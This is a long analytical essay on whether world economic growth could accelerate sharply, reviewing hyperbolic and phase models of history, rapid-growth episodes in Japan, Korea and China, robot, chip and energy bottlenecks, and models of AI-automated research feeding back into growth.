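Y is the size of the economy (or of the population, which Kremer used), s is a constant, and B is how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is steady whatever the size. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125. The economy would double infinitely many times within 2,000 years, which is called a singularity.

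Any B above 0 implies infinite output in a finite time, though a lower B takes longer to get there. At B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings takes a little over three times as long as the first.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with an ever-rising growth rate to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, evidently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of the world's population instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

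Roodman made the equation more realistic by adding random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry forward into later growth. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Starting from 2019, output in the fitted model becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That near-certainty assumes that the equation is right, which is in doubt. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, reports a more useful result from the model, a 50 percent chance that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043.

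The world economy has already fallen well behind a smooth growth curve that reaches infinity in 2047. On that curve, annual growth would have been about 6.5 percent in 2019 and would be nearly 9 percent in 2026. World output would have multiplied by 2.6 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

Roodman's model is the best statistical case for one continuous acceleration, but he found evidence of a break when he tested it. He checked whether the model could have predicted each part of the record from the data before it. If the model were right, actual outcomes would be scattered evenly across its predictions. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher each time than in at least 90 percent of the simulated histories, and the four most recent data points, all since 1990, were low in the predicted range. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent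 growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

He doesn't treat the infinity as a forecast. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, simulated output soars and then collapses. He infers that the world economy may be less stable than two calm centuries suggest, and that it could shoot up or crash.

Roodman's theoretical argument holds up better than the date. In standard growth models, if population, machines and technology all depend on output, growth almost always either accelerates or dies away. Robert Solow's 1950s model, still the textbook one, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates. Roodman argues that economists therefore have a ready explanation for accelerating growth but no equally simple one for the steady growth they are used to.

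### Growth in separate phases

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the same kind of data as showing a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this pattern to two million years of estimated output. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three phases.

| Phase | Output doubles every | Became the dominant phase |
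|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor in a fourth phase, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when that phase might begin, Hanson assumed that the economy would grow about as much during the industrial phase as it did during earlier ones. Depending on the details, he got dates from 1976 to 2120, two of which had already passed when he was writing.

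These figures are much less reliable than they look. The world economy has never doubled in close to 6.3 years. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the change from farming to industry was only half complete, and he put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years. If he was right, growth should have kept rising after 2000, but the next doubling took 19 years.

Hanson also fitted a simpler version, in which industry doubles output every 15 years. It puts the doubling time of the next phase anywhere from under three weeks to four years. At the slow end, growth would be about 19 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The simpler version did better in the one test he could run. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

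In the abstract of the final paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century. Two or three past transitions could hardly support a stronger claim. He has kept to the idea, though, and in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects that at some point in the next century or so the economy will switch, within about five years, to doubling every month or faster.

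### Whether the early data can settle it

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources for premodern growth and found almost no support for a continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. These estimates often show regional bursts of growth, which the archaeologists link to the start of intensive farming.

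An error in a single population estimate could make growth appear to accelerate when it actually slowed. The population history that Kremer and Roodman both used has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years after it, so growth accelerated. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is well within the 75 percent margin of error, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed.

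The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion below the post, but argued that throwing out the unreliable centuries removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without supplying any for separate phases. The better data from after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, which fits badly with sudden jumps between constant rates. A model with three phases also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

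Garfinkel replied that a single change of regime spread over a few hundred years would look just like the record after 1500. Luck may also have affected the timing, since potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World feed more people. He prefers phases mainly because farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, most people could not read, and organised research hardly existed. He doubts that one equation based on size could cover both kinds of society.

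Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above 0 produces a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. His own estimate from population data up to 1700 puts B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means steady growth, and its upper end is close to the value Roodman found for output, so the early data cannot rule out either steady or accelerating growth. Holden Karnofsky, who cites the long acceleration as one reason to expect dramatic change, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, but "reasonable" is too generous for the period before 1500.

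The dispute matters less for the distant future than it seems to. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the odds are better than even that it will jump at least once more, but that argument gives no date. Two jumps in 12,000 years would imply about a 0.3 percent chance of another beginning in any given twenty years. Christiano would count doublings of output instead of years, because changes seem to come faster when the economy grows faster. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so two jumps would imply a chance of roughly 13 percent per doubling, which now takes around twenty years.

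Neither number is very reliable, since each is based on only two events. But the estimate changes about fortyfold depending on how time is measured. Even the measure more favorable to a new regime makes one unlikely within two decades unless there is a specific reason to expect it, so anyone arguing that AI will bring one has to give such a reason.

### How slowly the Industrial Revolution raised growth

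The Industrial Revolution is the only change of regime for which historians have good measurements, and most of those are British. In the 1980s and 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the estimates of early British growth, which older accounts had described as a sudden take-off in the late eighteenth century. They estimated that output per person grew by only about 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and about 0.5 percent a year from 1800 to 1830, and by more than 1 percent a year only after that.

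*When Did Growth Begin?*, by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, uses wages and population to trace English productivity back to 1250. Wages alone would be misleading because they also rose when plagues made workers scarce. After correcting for this, the paper finds no productivity growth before about 1600, then growth of a few percent per decade for two centuries, and a clear acceleration from around 1810. Modern growth therefore began well before the steam engine mattered, and took more than two hundred years to reach anything like its modern pace.

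The new industries grew fast from the start, but they were small. If cotton mills make up 3 percent of an economy and their output grows 8 percent a year, they add about a quarter of a percentage point to total growth. The rest of the economy, from farming to building, changed slowly. Total growth rose as the fast-growing industries became a larger share of the economy and new methods spread to other industries.

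The same arithmetic could produce a much faster change with AI. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it reaches a tenth of total output, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. The only difference from cotton is how fast the new sector can keep growing once it is no longer tiny, which depends on factories, power supplies and customers as well as software.

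The decisive stretch of Britain's transition, from the 1760s to the 1830s, lasted about seventy years, less than the century or so that world output then took to double. Output doubles much faster today, so a new regime that took the same fraction of a doubling could arrive in fifteen or twenty years. But this is a single case, and nobody knows whether the speed of such a change depends on how fast the existing economy is growing.

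Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen's explanation of why growth rose first in Britain. Allen argues that expanding trade had made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable there and almost nowhere else. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution needed particular conditions, not just a large enough world economy. That weakens the case for extrapolating a growth curve, but AI could still create new conditions for faster growth.

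### Why the acceleration stopped

For most of history, families used extra output to raise more surviving children, which completed Kremer's loop. As countries became rich, parents began having fewer children and spending more on each, especially on education. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Output kept rising, but the extra output went into higher living standards instead of a larger workforce.

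Davidson uses the same change to explain the steady growth that followed. The estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that each doubling of research effort raises productivity by 25 percent. If the number of researchers grows by a steady 4 percent a year, it doubles about every 18 years, and productivity grows by roughly 1.3 percent a year indefinitely. Growth accelerates only if the number of researchers grows at a rising rate, which happens when higher output leads to more people.

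The case for explosive growth depends on machine workers restoring this feedback. The long record cannot show that such machines are possible. The earlier feedback was also very slow, because raising a worker takes about twenty years.

The explanation fits the American figures less well. According to Roodman, US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If steady growth depends on a steadily growing population, growth in output per person should have weakened long ago. It didn't, partly because Americans also use ideas from abroad and partly because a rising share of people in rich countries went into research, so the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. That share cannot rise forever, so Roodman thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries might be temporary and could give way to slower growth as easily as to faster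 growth.

### Two centuries of steady American growth

The best evidence against a coming change of regime is how little the American growth rate has changed. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and by 2019 it was nearly thirty times as large. For the last 150 years or so, the rate has stayed close to 2 percent except during wars and depressions. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the long-run rate, even after factories had spent decades reorganising around electric motors.

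World output grew faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but growth in the most technologically advanced economies did not speed up. Much of the increase came from countries such as Japan and China catching up by adopting methods that already existed.

One interpretation of this steadiness is that 2 percent growth already includes the effects of large inventions. Without electricity, growth would probably have slowed as the gains from steam and railways ran out. AI could be the next such invention, keeping growth at 2 percent rather than raising it. Proponents of explosive growth correctly answer that no earlier invention could replace people throughout the economy. But at several points in those 150 years, forecasters could have given good reasons why the newest technology was different from all the others, and a forecast of 2 percent growth would still have been more accurate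 than theirs.

The same record shows that ordinary growth can also transform an economy. Between 1870 and 1940, output per person in the United States roughly tripled, growing at an average of about 1.5 percent a year. Over the same period, the share of workers employed in farming fell from around half to less than a fifth, and the share of the population living in towns and cities rose from about a quarter to more than half.

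Homes changed even more. The economist Robert Gordon describes in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) how families in 1870 carried in water and fuel and lit their rooms with candles or lamps. By 1940, about 80 percent of homes had electricity, roughly 70 percent had running water and more than 40 percent had a refrigerator. GDP misses much of the benefit because it counts what a household paid for a water pipe but not the hours of carrying the pipe saved.

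Parts of this seventy-year change happened within two decades. Between 1910 and 1930, the number of registered cars in the United States rose from fewer than half a million to about 23 million, and the share of homes with electricity rose from less than a fifth to two thirds. But output per person grew no faster than usual over those twenty years.

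## How fast economies have been rebuilt, and how fast machines could build machines

American daily life changed a great deal between 1910 and 1930, while the economy grew at an ordinary rate. Several Asian countries later changed even more in twenty years, while growing much faster. *The Growth Report*, by an international commission on development, counted 13 economies that since 1950 had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more.

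Long spells of double-digit growth are much rarer. Werker (2012) looked for economies that averaged at least 10 percent a year over eight years. China met that standard throughout its development, and Botswana met it for a long time. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong met it only briefly, early in their rise, and South Korea never did.

### Twenty years in Japan, South Korea and China

| | Japan from 1950 | South Korea from 1963 | China from 1978 |
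|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, first 10 years | 8.3 percent | 9 to 11 percent | about 10 percent |
| Growth per year, first 20 years | 9.6 percent | 8 to 10 percent | nearly 10 percent |
| Size of the economy after 20 years | 6.3 times | 5 to 6.5 times | 6.5 times |
| Share of output invested | rose from about 20 to over 35 percent | rose from under 20 to about 30 percent | mostly 35 to 40 percent |
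| Share of workers in farming at the start | 48 percent | 63 percent | 71 percent |
| After 10 years | 33 percent | 50 percent | 59 percent |
| After 20 years | 19 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |

The Japanese growth rates combine five-year averages reported by the economist Kozo Yamamura. The other entries are rounded national statistics. South Korea's growth appears as a range because later revisions to its national accounts raised the estimates. Those revisions may also explain why South Korea is missing from Werker's list.

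Farming's share of employment in Japan fell almost as far in twenty years as the American share had in the seventy years after 1870. Two decades of growth at 7 to 10 percent are therefore enough to make an economy much larger and change how it is organised.

Japan's rapid postwar growth did not last. According to *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period* (Yoshioka and Kawasaki, 2016), growth often exceeded 10 percent from the mid-1950s, dropped to around 5 percent in the early 1970s, and has been between 1 and 3 percent since the early 1990s.

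### What these countries had that a leading economy lacks

Japan began rebuilding with plenty of workers and too few machines. Yoshioka and Kawasaki cite an estimate that the war destroyed a quarter of its wealth and a third of its production capacity, but a much smaller share of its labour force. Each new machine therefore added a lot to output.

Japan could also buy methods that other countries had already worked out. In 1970, Japan earned only 13 cents from selling technology abroad for every dollar it spent on foreign technology (Inoue 1995, *The Growth Experience of Japan*).

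Inoue divides the growth of the 1960s into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. Output grew by about 10 percent a year, and about two thirds of that came from adding machines and buildings. Inoue says three quarters, but that fits only the first half of the decade. Workers and capital moving between sectors, mainly out of farming, added less than one percentage point a year. The boom therefore came mainly from investment, with the capital stock growing by 12 to 13 percent a year while hours worked grew by only 1 percent.

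Inoue doubts the common assumption that Japan slowed down because it ran out of foreign methods to copy. TFP grew slightly faster in the late 1980s than in the early 1960s, while growth of the capital stock fell by about half. Inoue suspects weak demand, but his figures also show the yearly return on capital falling from 40 percent in the late 1960s to 19 percent in the late 1980s. Returns would fall like this if a country kept adding machines without adding workers to use them.

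A leading economy with capable robots could avoid that problem by building more robots to do the work. It would have no foreign methods to copy, but it could copy its own factories with robots in place of people. It would have to produce most of the new machinery itself, since no richer country could sell it better machines.

Before capable robots exist, displaced office workers might supply labor to growing industries, as farm workers did in Asia. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers, almost the same share as farming employed in South Korea in 1963. South Korea's farming share took twenty years to halve. A Korean farmer who moved to a shipyard usually became more productive. An accountant who becomes a roofer may not, but total output would still rise because AI would continue to do the accounting.

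### The American war economy

The United States during the Second World War came closer to sustained double-digit growth than any other leading economy has. Its real GDP almost doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing about 14 percent a year. But in 1939 roughly one American worker in six had no job and many factories stood partly idle, so much of the increase came from putting them back to work. Output fell in 1945 and 1946, when the government stopped buying weapons.

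Production of particular goods rose much faster than GDP. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases of sudden demand for complex goods. American output of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

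Production of planes and tanks could grow this quickly because it started small and drew factories, steel and workers from the rest of the economy. Car plants, for example, switched to making military vehicles. An economy cannot double all its output this way, because it would have nothing left to convert. Robot production could have a similar early surge, but that would be weak evidence of how fast total output could grow.

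### How long a stock of machines takes to double

Imagine a group of mines, power plants, factories and robots worth $100 billion that needs no human workers. In a year it makes $70 billion of new equipment of the same kinds, and $10 billion of its existing equipment wears out. The group grows by 60 percent a year, and if each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the whole stock doubles in about 14 months. In general,

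doubling time in years = 0.69 / (new equipment per unit of existing equipment − share that wears out)

Suppose people take half of the output for houses, food and holidays. The group makes $35 billion of new equipment and still loses $10 billion, so it grows by 25 percent. Doubling takes 33 months, more than twice as long as before, because worn-out machines still need replacing.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the real figures in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses US input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, production methods stayed the same, and the economy concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce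 itself. The table adds one cost at a time.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, factories run as they do now | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus time to build and install equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
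| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row corresponds to growth of about 26 percent a year on the left and 38 percent on the right. Only the second exceeds 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, but both are far above anything a large economy has sustained. Binder measures physical output because prices would change too much for GDP to be a useful guide.

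Erdil and Besiroglu's figures implied growth of only 5.5 percent if each machine worker needed as much other capital as an American worker has now. That figure is low partly because it assumes that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and partly because much of today's American capital is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a robot economy would not need to build more robots. By contrast, in Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times today's, and basic metals' share is 11 times today's.

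The estimate assumes a $30,000 robot, which would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and none can do a typical manual job. Binder also tests a case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much. At current factory hours, this lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years before counting the other costs. If these slowed growth about as much as they do in the table, the economy would grow by roughly 10 to 15 percent a year.

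Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar result in *The industrial explosion* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought. They assume AI can already do all cognitive work, and describe three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for example by telling an untrained person how to install a machine. Robots then replace those workers, and fully automated factories using current technology copy themselves about once a year. Much later, machines that build at a microscopic scale might copy themselves far faster. Nobody has demonstrated the technology for this last stage, so the annual doubling is the better comparison with Binder's estimate.

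According to both analyses, existing industrial methods allow double-digit growth, and probably explosive growth, if machines can do all physical work cheaply. Neither analysis shows that such machines are coming soon.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's economy to one better suited to copying itself. In the model, a planner directs investment towards fast growth while never letting consumption fall below today's level.

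Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, much as output of planes and tanks did during the war. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses their output as a rough measure of the whole economy, because producing anything takes energy. If the economy saves 30 percent of its output, factories run day and night, and new equipment takes half a year to start work, utility output doubles in 5.3 years and quadruples in 8.5.

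That works out at about 14 percent a year until the first doubling and 24 percent until the second. The saving rate is realistic, since Japan and China invested more than 30 percent for long periods. With a half-year delay, raising the saving rate to 50 percent shortens the first doubling by only a year, because there is a limit to how fast the machinery industry can expand.

Binder also works through a simpler case, in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 percent, about what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, total output still doubles in about twelve years, because the robot economy itself doubles every year or so.

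These dates count from full automation and assume that investors immediately recognise the opportunity. GATE made a similar assumption and predicted far too much investment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast of the whole century, but a few years matter a great deal to whether the economy changes by 2036 or 2046.

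Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. He argues that production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, since everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could take up the last one. This is right if nearly everybody can do that task. If it is heart surgery, most of the freed workers won't be able to do it, and the shortage will begin much sooner.

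### Robots

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

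The number of humanoid robots is growing from a tiny base, and buyers mostly want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms do far more useful work, but their production is growing slowly.

Building factories would not delay humanoid robots for long. In China, a company can build a suitable factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint. New factories in the West usually take two years or more, but an American carmaker can refit an existing plant in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest and no more than about 120,000 people to run them.

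The supply of reducers may be a bigger problem. Each robot joint needs one of these precision gearboxes to turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, the world could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

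In one scenario, robots become very useful at the end of 2027. Three years later, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These estimates exclude the effect of robots helping to build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the world's car factories could switch to making between 100 million and a billion robots a year. Those factories make about 90 million cars a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid robot factory produces about as many robots per square foot as a car factory produces cars, so the floor space is enough for only about 100 million robots a year, the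 bottom of that range. Production would reach the limit on reducers long before then.

In Binder's model, about 20 million robots are in use four years after automation begins, which is close to the optimistic end of Denain and Rivière's estimates. If the robots worked almost around the clock at human speed, they could put in as many hours as 88 million full-time workers.

### Chips and electricity

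Binder prices a current server with eight AI chips at about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. He uses the same central estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu, which implies that one server could do the work of about 130 people. Replacing the thinking of all 165 million people in the US labour force would take about 1.3 million servers. They would cost around $540 billion and use 15 gigawatts of electricity, about 3 percent of average US consumption.

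Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, so those manageable-looking figures could be far too low. If machine workers needed ten times as much computing, the servers would use almost a third of US electricity. At a hundred times as much, they would use about three times the country's total.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that advanced chips are the most likely bottleneck, because they are complex to make and production is slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but concedes that he has not studied the question in detail. In the fastest-growing economy he considers, data centres account for only half a percent of output.

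As reducers show, an input's small share of costs is weak evidence that it won't hold up growth. Input-output tables group thousands of products into a few hundred industries, so a shortage of one specialised machine doesn't show up in them. The reader's objection is strongest for the first few years, because with more time high prices would attract more producers, and chip designers could make more use of older kinds of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that production of AI chips already doubles roughly every year.

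Robots could use more electricity than the servers do on the central estimate. Binder assumes about one kilowatt per robot, so 100 million robots would use 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of current US consumption. The mines, smelters and factories that make everything else would add to that.

China, a very large economy, doubled its electricity generation in about six years, between 2000 and 2006. The United States would find this harder under current rules. Power projects that began operating there in 2023 had typically applied to connect to the grid about five years earlier. Robots could speed up construction, but they would not shorten the wait for permission.

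Binder thinks rules cannot stop an automated economy for long, because places that refuse robots would fall behind places that allow them. This is a good argument about the eventual outcome but a weaker one about timing, because a mine or a power line cannot simply move to a place that allows robots, and a ten-year delay would take up half of the two decades in question.

### Oil, minerals and building time

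Minerals would do little to slow growth over the first few doublings. Binder estimates that worse deposits would double or triple the equipment needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc. But mining accounts for about 1 percent of output, so this would lengthen the economy's doubling time by only a few percent.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power lengthens Binder's shortest doubling time, which ignores construction delays and consumption, from about 0.9 years to around 1.5. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little for a reliable supply, so the actual doubling time with solar would be longer.

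Slow construction has a similar effect. If every building took two years to become useful, doubling would take 1.4 years instead of 0.9. A two-year wait matters much more at this pace than it does today, because equipment put to work immediately could more than quadruple in that time.

### Why land matters more when machines are cheap

In the long run, the limits that are hardest to overcome come from inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose land earns 5 percent of all income. The table shows what happens when an economy multiplies every input except land, for two values of the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else.

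| Everything except land | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Land's share of income, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's amount | 1 | 1 | 5 percent |
| 10 times as much | 8.9 times | 6.9 times | 34 percent |
| 100 times as much | 79 times | 17 times | 84 percent |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 20 times | 100 percent |

When the elasticity is 0.5, land hardly matters at first but eventually limits the whole economy. A seaside town has only so much seafront, however cheap bricks and builders become. Once houses cost almost nothing to build, nearly the whole price of a seafront home is the price of the plot. As everything else becomes easier to produce, spending therefore shifts towards whatever is still scarce. This is the weak-links argument again, except that robots cannot remove this weak link by learning another task.

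Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that models of explosive growth are fragile for this kind of reason, since growth eventually fades if machines have even slightly diminishing returns. But the economy can grow a great deal before that happens. When the elasticity is 1, an economy that has multiplied its machines a hundredfold still gets 79 percent as much from each machine as it did at the start. When it is 0.5, the slowdown comes much sooner, but output can still rise almost sevenfold before land's share of income reaches a third.

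The elasticity is uncertain and differs between uses of land. Factories and solar panels can go in deserts, and buildings can be taller, so land is unlikely to prevent the first few doublings. Scarcity would matter sooner for homes in popular cities, farmland, and places with good access to water or power lines.

### If robots arrive ten years late

AI might automate cognitive work well before machines can wire a house or lift a patient. 80,000 Hours argues that AI would then run out of valuable things to do. Once every small decision had the equivalent of a hundred experts checking it, another chip would earn less than it cost. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula implies a similar limit.

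At elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output once, to 1.2 to 2 times its previous level. If that gain were spread over ten years and added to normal growth of 2 percent, the economy would grow by roughly 4 to 9 percent a year during the gap.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) is a technical note for Coefficient Giving's calculator of how AI would affect poorer countries. It starts with growth of 2 percent and takes its figure for growth under full automation, 18 percent, from an earlier model by Korinek and Suh. Growth rises to 7.7 percent if machines take over half of the tasks people do now, and to 12.1 percent if they take over three quarters.

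The first case is the closer match to automation without robots, because cognitive work accounts for about half of all pay in Jones and Tonetti's calculation. If machines took over those tasks in ten years along Latham-Proença's S-shaped path, growth would average about 4.6 percent and reach 7.7 percent only at the end. He tentatively assumes that the full transition takes fifteen years. Software and AI research change in the first few years, and power, factories and regulation take roughly another decade. In his central case, poorer countries follow ten years behind, so world growth would rise later than growth in the leading economies.

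Growth averaging 4 to 6 percent a year is the most reasonable estimate for a decade of cognitive automation without capable robots. The higher figures require every displaced office worker to become good at physical work very quickly, though instructions from AI could help. Growth could be much higher for a year or two if the change were concentrated in that time, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Faster research could also raise growth.

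At 4 to 6 percent annual growth, the economy would be 1.5 to 1.8 times its original size after ten years, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work by 2030 and robots could do nearly all physical work by 2040, Binder's first doubling would end around 2045. By then the economy would be three to three and a half times its 2030 size, with most of that growth coming in the last five years.

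## Whether automated research would keep growth accelerating

The estimate of 4 to 6 percent annual growth during a decade of cognitive automation is based on new technology arriving at about its usual pace. AI might speed up that pace by doing the work of scientists and engineers, including those who develop AI. Better AI could then do research faster, which would improve AI again. Whether this would keep economic growth accelerating depends on how much each round of discoveries contributes to the next.

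### More research, harder problems

Growth models usually describe technological progress as research effort multiplied by research productivity, the progress each unit of effort brings. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured both for a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

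*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the whole economy halves about every 13 years as a problem for anyone who expects AI to speed up innovation. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), some critics dispute this decline, arguing that ideas have become cheaper to produce or that the measurements are flawed. Others think new technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient.

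Even if research productivity is falling, growth could still accelerate, because research effort might grow faster than research productivity falls. Much depends on how much progress each doubling of effort eventually brings. Over about forty years, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. For the economy as a whole, the 25 percent rise in productivity that follows a doubling of effort is only about a third of a doubling.

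Suppose AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in research effort throughout the economy, and effort then grows at its usual pace. If ten times the effort at first brings ten times the progress, and firms use new ideas immediately, TFP growth jumps from 1 percent a year to 10. But researchers then use up the easier discoveries sooner, so growth falls to about 3 percent by the tenth year and 2 percent by the twentieth. It eventually returns to 1 percent, with productivity about twice as high as it would otherwise have been. Even a tenfold increase in research effort therefore raises the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating, research effort has to grow at a rising rate.

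### When discoveries pay for more discoveries

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out under what conditions AI could keep growth accelerating. They call any such growth "explosive", even if the rate is far below 30 percent a year.

The model includes ordinary production and three kinds of research: on AI software, on computer hardware, and on all other technology. Better software and chips increase the amount of work AI can do. So does higher output, because the economy can afford more chips. The extra AI work then speeds up production and research.

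For example, suppose AI does 20 percent of hardware research and the amount of AI work doubles. Hardware research effort rises by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15 percent. Each doubling of effort brings about five doublings in chip performance, so a fifth of a doubling eventually makes chips twice as good. That doubles the amount of AI work again, so the process can continue without adding human researchers.

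Adding up the contributions from all four activities gives the condition for accelerating growth:

production + software / 1 + hardware / 0.2 + general research / 3.1 > 1

Each word stands for the share of that work that AI does. The numbers 1, 0.2 and 3.1 measure how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. Dividing by 0.2 is the same as multiplying by 5, so automating hardware research counts five times as much as automating software research.

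| What AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| 13 percent of all four activities | 0.95 |
| 20 percent of hardware research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All general research and nothing else | 0.32 |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.32 |

Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 13 percent if AI automates all four activities equally. With the rounded numbers used here, the sum reaches 1 at just under 14 percent. Hardware contributes more than two thirds of the sum, so the low threshold depends on chip research remaining as productive as it was over the past few decades. If doubling research effort doubled chip performance only twice, AI would have to do 23 percent of each of the four activities.

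Software research alone is near the threshold for sustaining acceleration, so small differences in the estimate matter a great deal. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note based partly on work by two of the same economists, reports that each doubling of software research effort brings about 1.2 doublings in AI performance, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives roughly even odds that fully automated software research could sustain acceleration. For chip technology, it estimates about four doublings and odds of 65 percent. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

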